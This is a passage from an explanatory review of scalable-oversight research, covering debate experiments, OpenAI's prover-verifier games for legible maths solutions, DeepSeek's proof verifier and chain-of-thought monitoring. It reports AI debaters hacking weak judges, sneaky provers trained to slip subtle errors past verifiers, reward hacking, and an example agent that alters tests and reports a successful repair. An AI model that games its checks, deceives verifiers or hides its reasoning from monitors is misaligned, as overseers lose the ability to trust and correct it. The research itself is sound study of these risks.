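Michael and colleagues read the two sets of results as a trend in which debate becomes more accurate and consultancy less accurate as experts become more skilled, from GPT-4 to trained human debaters. Amplified oversight would need such a trend, but this one rests on two points that differ in much more than skill. Data collection was also uneven, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy baseline until June, and the participants changed over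 that time. They also warned that the dishonest debaters may not have found the best ways to cheat, and that a debate might produce arguments too complex for a judge to follow.

### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

Anthropic was meanwhile testing debates between language models. In an autumn 2023 progress update, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported on debaters Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning and a judge it had trained on labelled examples, again with QuALITY questions. Google DeepMind researchers later described the results as promising. But the debates had only one turn, which left little room for rebuttal, and no people judged them.

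Radhakrishnan also worked on *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), with other researchers from University College London, Anthropic and several smaller organisations. The researchers again hid a science-fiction story from the judge and used software to mark genuine quotations. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, debated for three rounds. To make each argument more persuasive, the researchers had the model write sixteen versions, then used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade a judge. This method, which they call best-of-16 sampling, requires no answer key because the second model selects only for persuasiveness.

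| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story. Its accuracy fell to 48% when the researchers hid the text and rose to 76% with debate, which recovered about 60% of the loss. People were better judges than the model in every format, and their confidence helped predict whether they were right. In ordinary debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly.

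The study's main contribution was to vary how persuasive the debaters were. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between twenty debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, a debater rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. When debaters faced copies of themselves, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, chose the correct answer more often if the debaters were more highly rated. Persuasiveness helped debaters on either side, but it helped those arguing for the correct answer more. With consultants, however, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

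This is some evidence for the assumption in the original debate proposal that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers called it weak evidence, and their other tests suggest that refutation may have contributed little to the result. Neither additional rounds nor letting judges question the debaters made judges more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when it saw only the quotations than when it also saw the arguments, and it did worst with arguments alone. Two years earlier, Parrish and colleagues had also found that extracts from the text helped human judges and that adding arguments did not help further.

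The debaters' behaviour may also have helped the correct answer win. Companies train commercial models partly to be honest, and these models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, although the researchers adjusted the instructions to reduce this. It remained unclear whether debate would work with a model willing to deceive.

### The hidden text

The positive results up to this point share a confound, which is that the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The judge could follow the argument and lacked only facts, which verified quotations could supply. Scalable oversight is also meant for cases in which the judge has all the information but still cannot tell whether the reasoning is sound. For example, a quotation cannot settle whether a long proof contains an error. Khan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and added that a debater who did not have to quote genuine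 evidence could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions with two possible answers each. In three sets, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In the other six, the judge and the debaters had the same information, so the debaters' only advantage over a weaker judge was their greater ability. Five of these six covered school mathematics, formal logic, university-level exams, graduate-level science and questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and the sixth combined text with images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were that model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B.

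Debate again beat consultancy on all three task types. But consultancy is an easy baseline, because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who ignored the consultant might do better. Kenton and colleagues therefore also compared debate with direct answering, in which the judge model reads the question and responds without help. An oversight method that requires several calls to a stronger model should do better than the judge alone.

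When the text was hidden from the judge, debate improved on direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better when they could read the text themselves. On tasks with no hidden text, most of debate's advantage disappeared. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than direct answering did (p = 0.037), but the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than without one, though the Gemini 1.5 Pro result is weak evidence about oversight because that judge was as capable as the debaters. The researchers regarded GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, and concluded that debate gave these two a small benefit or none. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

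Several findings from the reading tasks also became weaker. More persuasive debaters still led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was small, and it was hard to see on the tasks without hidden text. Choosing the best of four arguments did not make the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues considered this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since selecting arguments this way is a rough substitute for training.

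The source of the errors also shifted from the debaters to the judge. When people misjudged debates in Khan and colleagues' study, the most common reason was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of the wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem in 46% of the wrong verdicts in their study. A better debater could fix such mistakes. Google DeepMind's researchers read twelve debates about formal logic that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. In eleven of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. A better debater can do little to help a judge that fails to follow a correct objection. However, twelve debates is a small sample, and the judge was a model instead of a person.

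### When the model chooses its own answer

A second reason to be careful with consultancy as a baseline is that the consultant's answer is randomly assigned, whereas a deployed model usually argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by selecting the existing transcripts in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. They called this open consultancy, a format that the researcher Fabien Roger had proposed. In open debate, one debater defends the answer the model prefers and the opponent defends the other.

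On the tasks without hidden text or images, the model preferred the correct answer 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would be just as accurate overall but would catch none of its mistakes, so the researchers separated the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. In open consultancy, the consultant persuaded the judge about equally often in both. In open debate, judges did slightly worse when the model was right and much better when it was wrong. Debate therefore improved soundness, in the sense used earlier for interactive proofs, but slightly reduced completeness.

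This may be the study's most useful result for training. If a developer rewards a model whenever it convinces a weak judge, open consultancy would reinforce the model's errors along with its correct answers, while debate would reinforce fewer of the errors. But on the tasks with hidden text, open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts overall, because the model was right so often that the judge was usually right to agree with it. Which method is better depends on how often the model is wrong and how harmful a missed error is.

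Kenton and colleagues described their results as weakly promising and gave two reasons for remaining optimistic. They had prompted models to debate but had not trained them to do it. The judges were also models from companies that mostly train models to answer questions, so they may have had little training in reading debates. Either reason might explain the small effects, but testing them would require experiments that the 2024 study did not include.

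### Trained debaters and human judges

Some researchers have trained debaters through self-play, in which a model learns by debating copies of itself. Arnesen and colleagues did this at NYU in 2024 and found that judges became more accurate, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). This supports Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters lead judges to better verdicts, which was based on best-of-16 sampling rather than training.

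A judge's accuracy matters for training only if its verdicts produce a better model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which extends Arnesen's code and had support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports the benefit named in its title. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF except that a model supplies the ratings. It found less reward hacking with debate, meaning that the model being trained less often scored well without doing the task as intended. Developers use RLAIF, so a gain over it is more informative than a gain over consultancy, in which the consultant must lie half the time.

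Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning, using a weaker language model as the judge. The models became more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Earlier experiments could hardly have detected this, because choosing the best of sixteen arguments exploits a judge's weaknesses far less than thousands of rounds of training do. Michael and colleagues had anticipated something like this in 2023, when they wrote that only stronger optimisation would reveal whether dishonest debaters had a winning strategy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* leaves for later work both judges that are harder to hack and the "fuzzy" tasks that no program can score, where oversight matters most.

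The October 2026 study found that people correct their judgements through debate, while weaker AI models do not. Khan and colleagues had already found human judges more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, and Google DeepMind's logic debates suggested that a model could read a valid objection without acting on it. These results make it risky to draw conclusions about human overseers from experiments that use only language models as judges, as Kenton and colleagues' study did. Debate may work better for people than that study implied. But a developer who wants to train a model on millions of debates cannot ask a person to judge each one, and the cheaper AI judges appear to be less reliable.

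Panels of judges are one possible remedy, and the October study varied their size, their composition and how their votes were combined. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) had shown that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, a risk that a more varied panel might reduce. In an earlier study of debates by Khan and colleagues, combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Repeated votes by GPT-4-Turbo added only about four percentage points. Asking one model several times mostly removes its random mistakes, but a trained debater would exploit the mistakes the model makes every time.

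The newer experiments confirm that debate can improve a training signal, and their evidence is stronger because they compare debate with a method in actual use. They also make it seem less likely that a small model can judge debates unsupervised. They don't settle whether debate helps on tasks where the judge lacks ability and no answer key exists, including those with obfuscated arguments, which contain errors that neither debater can find.

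The table compares the experiments from 2022 to 2024 and shows gains in judge accuracy, in percentage points, where the studies report figures. The first row covers plain conversation with a model, and the other rows cover debate.

| Study | Gap between the AI or debaters and the judge | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Knowledge on exam questions, reading time on QuALITY | Person alone | +18 on exam questions, +28 on QuALITY |
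| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Reading time | Extracts without arguments | −3, not significant |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Hidden story | Consultancy | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Hidden story | Consultancy | −2, not significant |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Hidden story | Consultancy | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Hidden story | Question only | +28 |
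| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Hidden story | Consultancy | +22 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Hidden story | Question only | +28 |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden text | Information, plus ability for the weaker judges | Direct answering without the text | Positive, except for the weakest judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, no hidden text or images | Ability, for the weaker judges | Consultancy | Positive |
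| Kenton and colleagues, no hidden text or images | Ability, for the weaker judges | Direct answering | Small for GPT-3.5, not significant for Gemini 1.0 Pro, negative for Gemma 7B |

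## OpenAI's 2024 experiment in training legible solutions

Training a model only to reach correct answers can make its work harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues found this when they trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. A program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the answer key. The model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although their final answers were still correct.

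The researchers showed contractors solutions from different stages of this training and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each one was valid. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from highly trained models as on those from less trained ones, and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where people most need to catch mistakes.

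In most of the debate experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. In OpenAI's experiment, the contractors could see the whole problem and solution, and lacked only the time or skill to follow the solution. Kirchner and colleagues addressed this by having a much weaker model check the solutions during training. Their project came from the games group of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and three of the six researchers had left the company by the time the paper appeared in July 2024.

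### The prover-verifier game

The method adapts a game from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. A verifier answers a yes-or-no question and scores well when it is right. A more powerful prover sends it a message and scores well whenever the verifier answers yes, even when that answer is wrong. Unlike debate, the game has no opponent to expose a false message, so the verifier has to learn which messages it can confirm for itself.

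Whether the game leads to reliable checking depends on the order of play. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, so the prover does best to reveal nothing. If the verifier sees the question before committing, it can settle on the right answer to that question without learning to check anything. Anil and colleagues proved that the game leads to reliable checking when the verifier commits first, without knowing the question, and the prover then responds as well as it can. If both commit at the same time, reliable checking is one possible outcome, but the verifier may instead ignore the prover.

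In one test by Anil and colleagues, the verifier had to decide whether a grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign, but could process only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When the grid contained no blue plus, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, and the verifier still rejected nearly every false claim. A verifier trained alongside a prover that always cooperated rejected none of them.

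Kirchner and colleagues carried the game over to worked solutions in ordinary language. For a problem *x*, let *h(x)* be the solution from a helpful prover, and let *v* be the verifier's score between 0 and 1. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the key. Their two conditions are:

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, *h(x)* is correct and *v(x, h(x))* = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover *s* in the same model family and every problem *x*, if *s(x)* is incorrect, then *v(x, s(x))* = 0.

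The paper's Theorem 1 shows that the game is at an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, exactly when both of these conditions hold. The theorem assumes that the verifier commits first and that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions.

The proof checks what each player could gain by changing strategy. When both conditions hold, no player can gain, because the verifier makes no errors, the helpful prover earns the maximum, and the sneaky prover cannot get a wrong solution accepted. If a condition fails, the game is not at an equilibrium, because at least one player could do better. If the helpful prover answers some problem wrongly, it would earn more with a correct solution. If the verifier rejects a correct solution, it is making an error that a better verifier would avoid. If some wrong solution receives a score above zero, the sneaky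 prover would earn more by writing that one.

This reasoning assumes that a perfect verifier exists, which is hard to justify when the verifier is a model chosen for its weakness. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that language models cannot represent every possible rule and that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. The theorem therefore supports the design of the game but does not prove that a verifier trained in it is reliable.

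A hand-written verifier avoids that uncertainty. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) trained a small GPT model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer to a simple checking algorithm. The model proved its answer 60.3% of the time after training on example proofs, and 96.7% of the time when the examples were annotated. This approach requires a task for which someone can write the checking algorithm. OpenAI wanted a method for written arguments in general, so it had to train its verifier.

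### How the training works

Kirchner and colleagues started from GSM, a public dataset of grade-school maths problems, and added 100,000 synthetic problems generated with ChatGPT. They randomly split the problems in half, using one half to train the verifier and the other to train the prover, so the verifier could not have memorised answers to the problems on which it would score the prover. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had received light training on human-written mathematics, but the prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's.

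Each round begins with training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, some from the original prover and some from the provers of earlier rounds. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. The training treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which solution is correct. A one-point difference counts as a 73% chance that the higher-scoring solution is the correct one, and the training adjusts the scores to make such predictions more accurate. A small penalty on large scores keeps the scores centred on zero.

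The balance between correct and incorrect solutions prevents a failure that occurred in *RL Tango* (2025), a later project that also trained a solver and a verifier together. Its solver was mostly wrong at first, so most of the verifier's early training examples were incorrect solutions. Without a correction for this imbalance, the verifier's training collapsed.

The researchers then trained the prover, a single language model, by reinforcement learning. Its instructions assigned it either a helpful or a sneaky role. The helpful role was to solve the problem correctly and clearly, while the sneaky role was to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer, without pointing it out. The instructions described this flaw as a study aid for the user. In the main experiment, the researchers ended a round once the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful role's correct ones.

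Those deceptive solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models restart from their original state each round, so only the verifier's data changes. A trick that worked in one round should no longer work in the next, so the prover has to find another. Kirchner and colleagues call this procedure checkability training.

### A reward that puts convincingness first

The researchers tried several rewards for the prover. For the one that improved legibility most, the prover writes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role, and the verifier scores them. A solution fits the role if it is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky one. A solution that scores above the batch average gains the difference between its score and the average if it fits the role, and loses that amount if it does not. Every solution at or below the average receives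 −1, whether or not it fits the role.

In this invented example, a batch of four solutions receives scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The table shows the reward for each solution in either role. The last column shows an alternative that the researchers also tested, in which the reward equals the verifier's score if the solution fits the role and −2 if it does not.

| Solution | Verifier score | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role | Alternative reward, helpful role |
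|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing solution in the third row receives −1, while the wrong but mildly convincing one in the second row receives −0.5. This violates a condition of Theorem 1, which requires every solution that fits the role to receive a higher reward than every solution that does not. The alternative reward meets the condition but worked worse. The verifier did not become steadily harder to fool, and it became easier to fool between the first and third rounds.

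Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the alternative reward lets the helpful and sneaky roles develop different styles. Since helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, a verifier can then do well by recognising the style, and it learns little about mathematics. To test for this, they trained a very small model to tell the roles apart. Under the reward they preferred, its accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but only at chance level in the last. Under the alternative, the roles remained easy to distinguish throughout.

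A third version dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score, much as in ordinary RLHF. Over several rounds, this training also made verifiers harder to exploit. It did not measurably help people judge the solutions, though the human data on this point came from a flawed pilot study.

### Accuracy gained and accuracy given up

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they could check its work about as well as the original model's, which had learned from human-written solutions but was much less accurate. OpenAI reported that the method raised accuracy half as much as training for correct answers alone.

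The other half of the accuracy gain is the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the legible model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. If those figures are right, the original model must have scored about 40%, and training for legibility reduced the gain by 20 percentage points.

The human evidence for the helpful prover is fairly solid. Seventy-five contractors gave 15,983 judgements, and each saw a random mix of solutions, half of them correct. Nobody worked for more than four hours, which limited practice and fatigue. The contractors had no calculator or scratch paper and did not learn whether their judgements were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than guessing. They also dropped problems for which a model's solutions were all correct or all wrong,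 about a third of the problems in each round, so the results cover problems of medium difficulty for the model.

The size of the tax is less certain. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated it, because they made the model's working and its explanation the same text. But they acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier and obtained a less accurate but more legible model, which would have been a stronger baseline to compare the game against. They did not because they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

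### How weak the verifier can be

The results depended heavily on the gap in ability between the two models. Training produced the same pattern of improvement when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. For example, when asked for the age of a girl's father, one such prover repeatedly wrote that it would define some useful notation, then answered 385 dollars.

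Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, while a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both failures.

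This range complicates the use of small models as stand-ins for people. If it holds for stronger provers, their verifiers will have to be larger too. The 2024 result shows that solutions that suited one small verifier also suited people checking school mathematics. The experiment could not test whether solutions written for a much larger verifier would still suit people.

Within the workable range, larger verifiers resisted attack better. To test them, the researchers trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. After the first round, none of these learned within 8,000 training steps to fool verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Some still fooled verifiers with a thousandth of it until the fourth round. The researchers say these attacks were far from exhaustive, so the results show that the verifier became harder to deceive, but not that deceiving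 it became impossible.

### Subtler errors and the flawed pilot

The sneaky solutions also changed. Early ones contained many obvious mistakes or wandered off the subject. One, about a boy who sells 60% of his lemonade, contained several paragraphs of speculation about his motives and relatives. A later one answers a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. Its only error is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, it rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and each person pays $100 instead of $75.

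GPT-4 found the same shift when it graded the solutions piece by piece. The worst piece stayed very poor while the average improved, which suggests that errors were becoming confined to a single step. Kirchner and colleagues thought such a prover might supply tampered solutions for training critique models like CriticGPT, which had been trained on bugs that people inserted.

There is weaker evidence that these errors also became harder for people to spot. The paper's abstract includes this claim, but the evidence comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have improved their accuracy in later rounds, while fatigue should have reduced it. Their accuracy fell, but fatigue could have caused this even if the errors had not become subtler. The researchers disclose the problem in an appendix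 and in the notes to the affected charts.

### Easy problems with known answers

Kirchner and colleagues used only one dataset, which they describe as relatively easy, with fairly standardised solutions. Its labels covered only final answers, so a solution that reached the right number through a faulty step counted as correct during training. The experiment left open whether legibility would carry over to problems without known answers.

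The method may not suit some tasks. People easily recognise a face but cannot explain in words why it belongs to a particular person, and a model could not write a checkable argument for this either. The game also allowed only one message from the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which extends prover-verifier games to other forms of exchange, notes that OpenAI trained only on the protocol introduced by Anil and colleagues. Kirchner and colleagues expected that a verifier able to ask questions would learn from far fewer examples. Theorists have since returned to games with a single prover.

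### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues proposed reducing the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. One would reason freely to reach the most accurate answer, and the other would turn that reasoning into a solution that people can check. They also proposed the split for safety, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks might teach it to hide its intentions. Using a separate explainer would keep that pressure off the original chain of thought.

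Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tested the proposal. They trained a solver to give correct answers, then froze it. A translator, in either a faithful or a sneaky role, rewrote the solver's work for a small verifier. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer even if it was wrong, so Kim and Lee needed a different definition of completeness. A prover that makes a mistake fails OpenAI's definition, while theirs requires the verifier to accept the solutions that are correct, so a system can be checkable and still sometimes wrong. They proved a theorem for their game that parallels OpenAI's.

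| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---:|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

On these figures, the translator removes the tax almost completely. But its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator could preserve accuracy largely by copying. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because Kim and Lee's version of that game recovered only about a quarter of the possible gain, while OpenAI's had recovered half. Kim and Lee used much smaller models, changed parts of the training, and did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which they acknowledge may be another main cause of its low score.

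Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations legible. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but one of their samples gives reason to doubt that they are legible. In the problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver must find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126 and then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator works out the same two numbers and answers 126. The two solutions differ mainly in the last line, and a reader would need the missing addition to tell which one is correct.

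Separating the solver from the translator also changes what a checker learns. The translator can produce a sound argument for an answer that the solver reached by faulty reasoning or a lucky guess. That argument is enough to check the answer, but it gives little evidence about whether to trust the solver next time.

### Harder mathematics

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has trained a prover and a verifier together on problems far harder than OpenAI's. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked on olympiad proofs, which may have no final number to compare with an answer key. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict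 its grade.

A verifier could still predict the right grade for a bad proof while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained another model to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade. By that model's scoring, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades remained just as accurate. CriticGPT had also reported faults that did not exist.

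The prover had to assess its own work as well as write it. For output in the required format, its reward was:

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The self-assessment scores well only if it predicts the verifier's grade and its criticisms are justified. A worthless proof can still score 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies every fault, but it scores zero if the self-assessment rates the proof as perfect. Shao and colleagues added this term because a prover asked to write and judge a proof in one go tended to rate it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

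Automated grading also reduced the need for human labels. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further runs voted on whether the faults it reported were real. A proof with enough confirmed faults received the lowest grade that any analysis had given it, and one with no confirmed faults received full marks. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and its grades agreed well with those of experts in spot checks. However, if every run misses a fault, the flawed proof enters the training data with full marks.

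The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. A learned verifier therefore provided a useful training signal for problems far harder than school arithmetic, without final-answer keys.

DeepSeek aimed to improve capability, however, and its experiment tests OpenAI's claim about legibility only indirectly. The final system used one model as both prover and verifier, so it had no weak checker, and nobody measured whether the proofs became easier for people to check. DeepSeek's verifier also never faced a prover trained to deceive it, so its success does not contradict OpenAI's finding that an equal-sized verifier failed to become more robust against such a prover.

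Other projects borrowed OpenAI's adversarial training set-up, but mainly to produce better solvers or better critics. *SPC* (2025) trained a "sneaky generator" to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical reasoning and a critic to catch them, which improves the checker but doesn't change the solver's style. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), the prover isn't told whether the criticism it receives comes from a helpful critic or a misleading one, and must either keep or revise its solution. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), Liu, Ye and colleagues trained a solver alongside a model that judges short sections of its reasoning, and reported higher accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

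In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito returned to the observation that prompted OpenAI's experiment. They examined 84,396 chains of thought from twelve openly available models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. To measure legibility, they cut each chain off at many points, gave the beginning to a much weaker model, and recorded how often that model reached the right answer. A chain scores well if the weak model can use it throughout, not only when it is close to the answer.

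More accurate models tended to score slightly worse (a correlation of −0.39), and differences in length did not explain this. The most accurate of the twelve, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh. But the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, came first, so a capable model's reasoning can still be useful to a weaker one. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training for correct answers, because the models differ in many other ways.

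Roytburg and colleagues measured how much a chain of thought helps a weak model finish a problem, using only chains that ended in a correct answer. Helping a weak model find a mistake is a different task, but they found some connection between the two. On mathematics and logic, their score helped predict how well weak models could verify a chain of thought. The connection was weaker on questions that depended more on factual knowledge, where a checker cannot confirm a claim by following the steps.

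## OpenAI after 2024: reasoning kept readable by not training it

OpenAI published its legibility experiment in July 2024, after closing the team that ran it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned in May. OpenAI then told the other members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled its promise of computing power to the team. OpenAI told Wired that other research groups at the company would absorb the team's work, Quartz reported. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped write the 2022 alignment plan, was to lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo (2024).

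Schulman had left by August, when Fortune (2024) listed him among a series of departures. Also on the list were Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills, who had worked on the 2022 critique paper, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Yuri Burda, who had worked on the prover-verifier paper. Leike and Harri Edwards had already gone, so OpenAI had lost at least four of the six people who wrote the prover-verifier paper. Leike, who said on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", moved to Anthropic. He and Kirchner both co-wrote a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The work on critics was less disrupted, since Maja Trębacz stayed and helped turn the idea into OpenAI's code reviewer.

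OpenAI published no direct sequel to the prover-verifier paper. The departures and the end of the team are documented, and they are a plausible cause, but this is an inference, and OpenAI still had the models, the data and some of the people who had trained critics. The method's limits may also have mattered, because it needed an answer key and made the model less accurate. OpenAI's next generation of models, which appeared two months after the paper and wrote their reasoning separately from their answers, may have made the experiment look less relevant.

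### Reports of a "universal verifier"

OpenAI may have continued to train verifiers without publishing the work. In 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that the company had a "universal verifier", which would extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can score. Second-hand summaries describe a model that uses various sources to check and grade another model's answers.

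The name "universal verifier" suggests a connection with the prover-verifier games, and proverestimator, a pseudonymous forum user, asked whether the two were similar, but the link is speculative. The 2024 method depended on a verifier much weaker than the prover and on a prover trained to deceive it, and the summaries mention neither. One reader interpreted the universal verifier as having more computing power and information than the model it grades, which would reverse the 2024 arrangement. Such a verifier could reward correct answers without making them easier for a weaker checker to follow. OpenAI would have to describe the system to establish a link, and neither the summaries nor the forum post includes such a description. The Codex reviewer and the automated checks that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 are better evidence of how OpenAI uses models to check other models'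 work.

### Reasoning that nobody grades

In the 2024 experiment, contractors checked the same text the model used to reason, so any reward for clear writing also changed how the model reasoned. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, write a long chain of thought before they act or answer, so a developer can score the result alone and let the chain of thought change in whatever way helps the model reach it.

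*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning model's chain of thought to a neural network's internal activations. Training shapes both only through their contribution to the final answer, so the chain of thought can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Earlier models also reasoned step by step when asked, but that reasoning was part of their output, so training pushed it to look helpful and harmless too.

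Readable reasoning lets developers use a chain-of-thought monitor, an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour.

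Monitorability is different from legibility in Kirchner and colleagues' sense. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent alters the tests instead. Its final message may be legible and describe a successful repair without mentioning the altered tests, while its reasoning does mention them. A monitor only needs to find the sentence in the reasoning that mentions the change, and can ignore technical detail it doesn't understand.

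Chain-of-thought monitoring therefore belongs partly to both approaches, legible outputs and stronger checkers. The monitor is an AI that helps the checker, as in amplified oversight. But monitoring works only if the model's reasoning is readable, and OpenAI hopes to keep it readable by not training it directly.

In the 2024 experiment, training for correct answers alone made the model's solutions largely unintelligible, which is a reason to doubt that this will be enough. OpenAI's later policy is still to follow Kirchner and colleagues' advice not to train the reasoning itself for clarity, and OpenAI accepts the risk that the reasoning will drift away from ordinary language.

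### Why penalising bad reasoning can backfire

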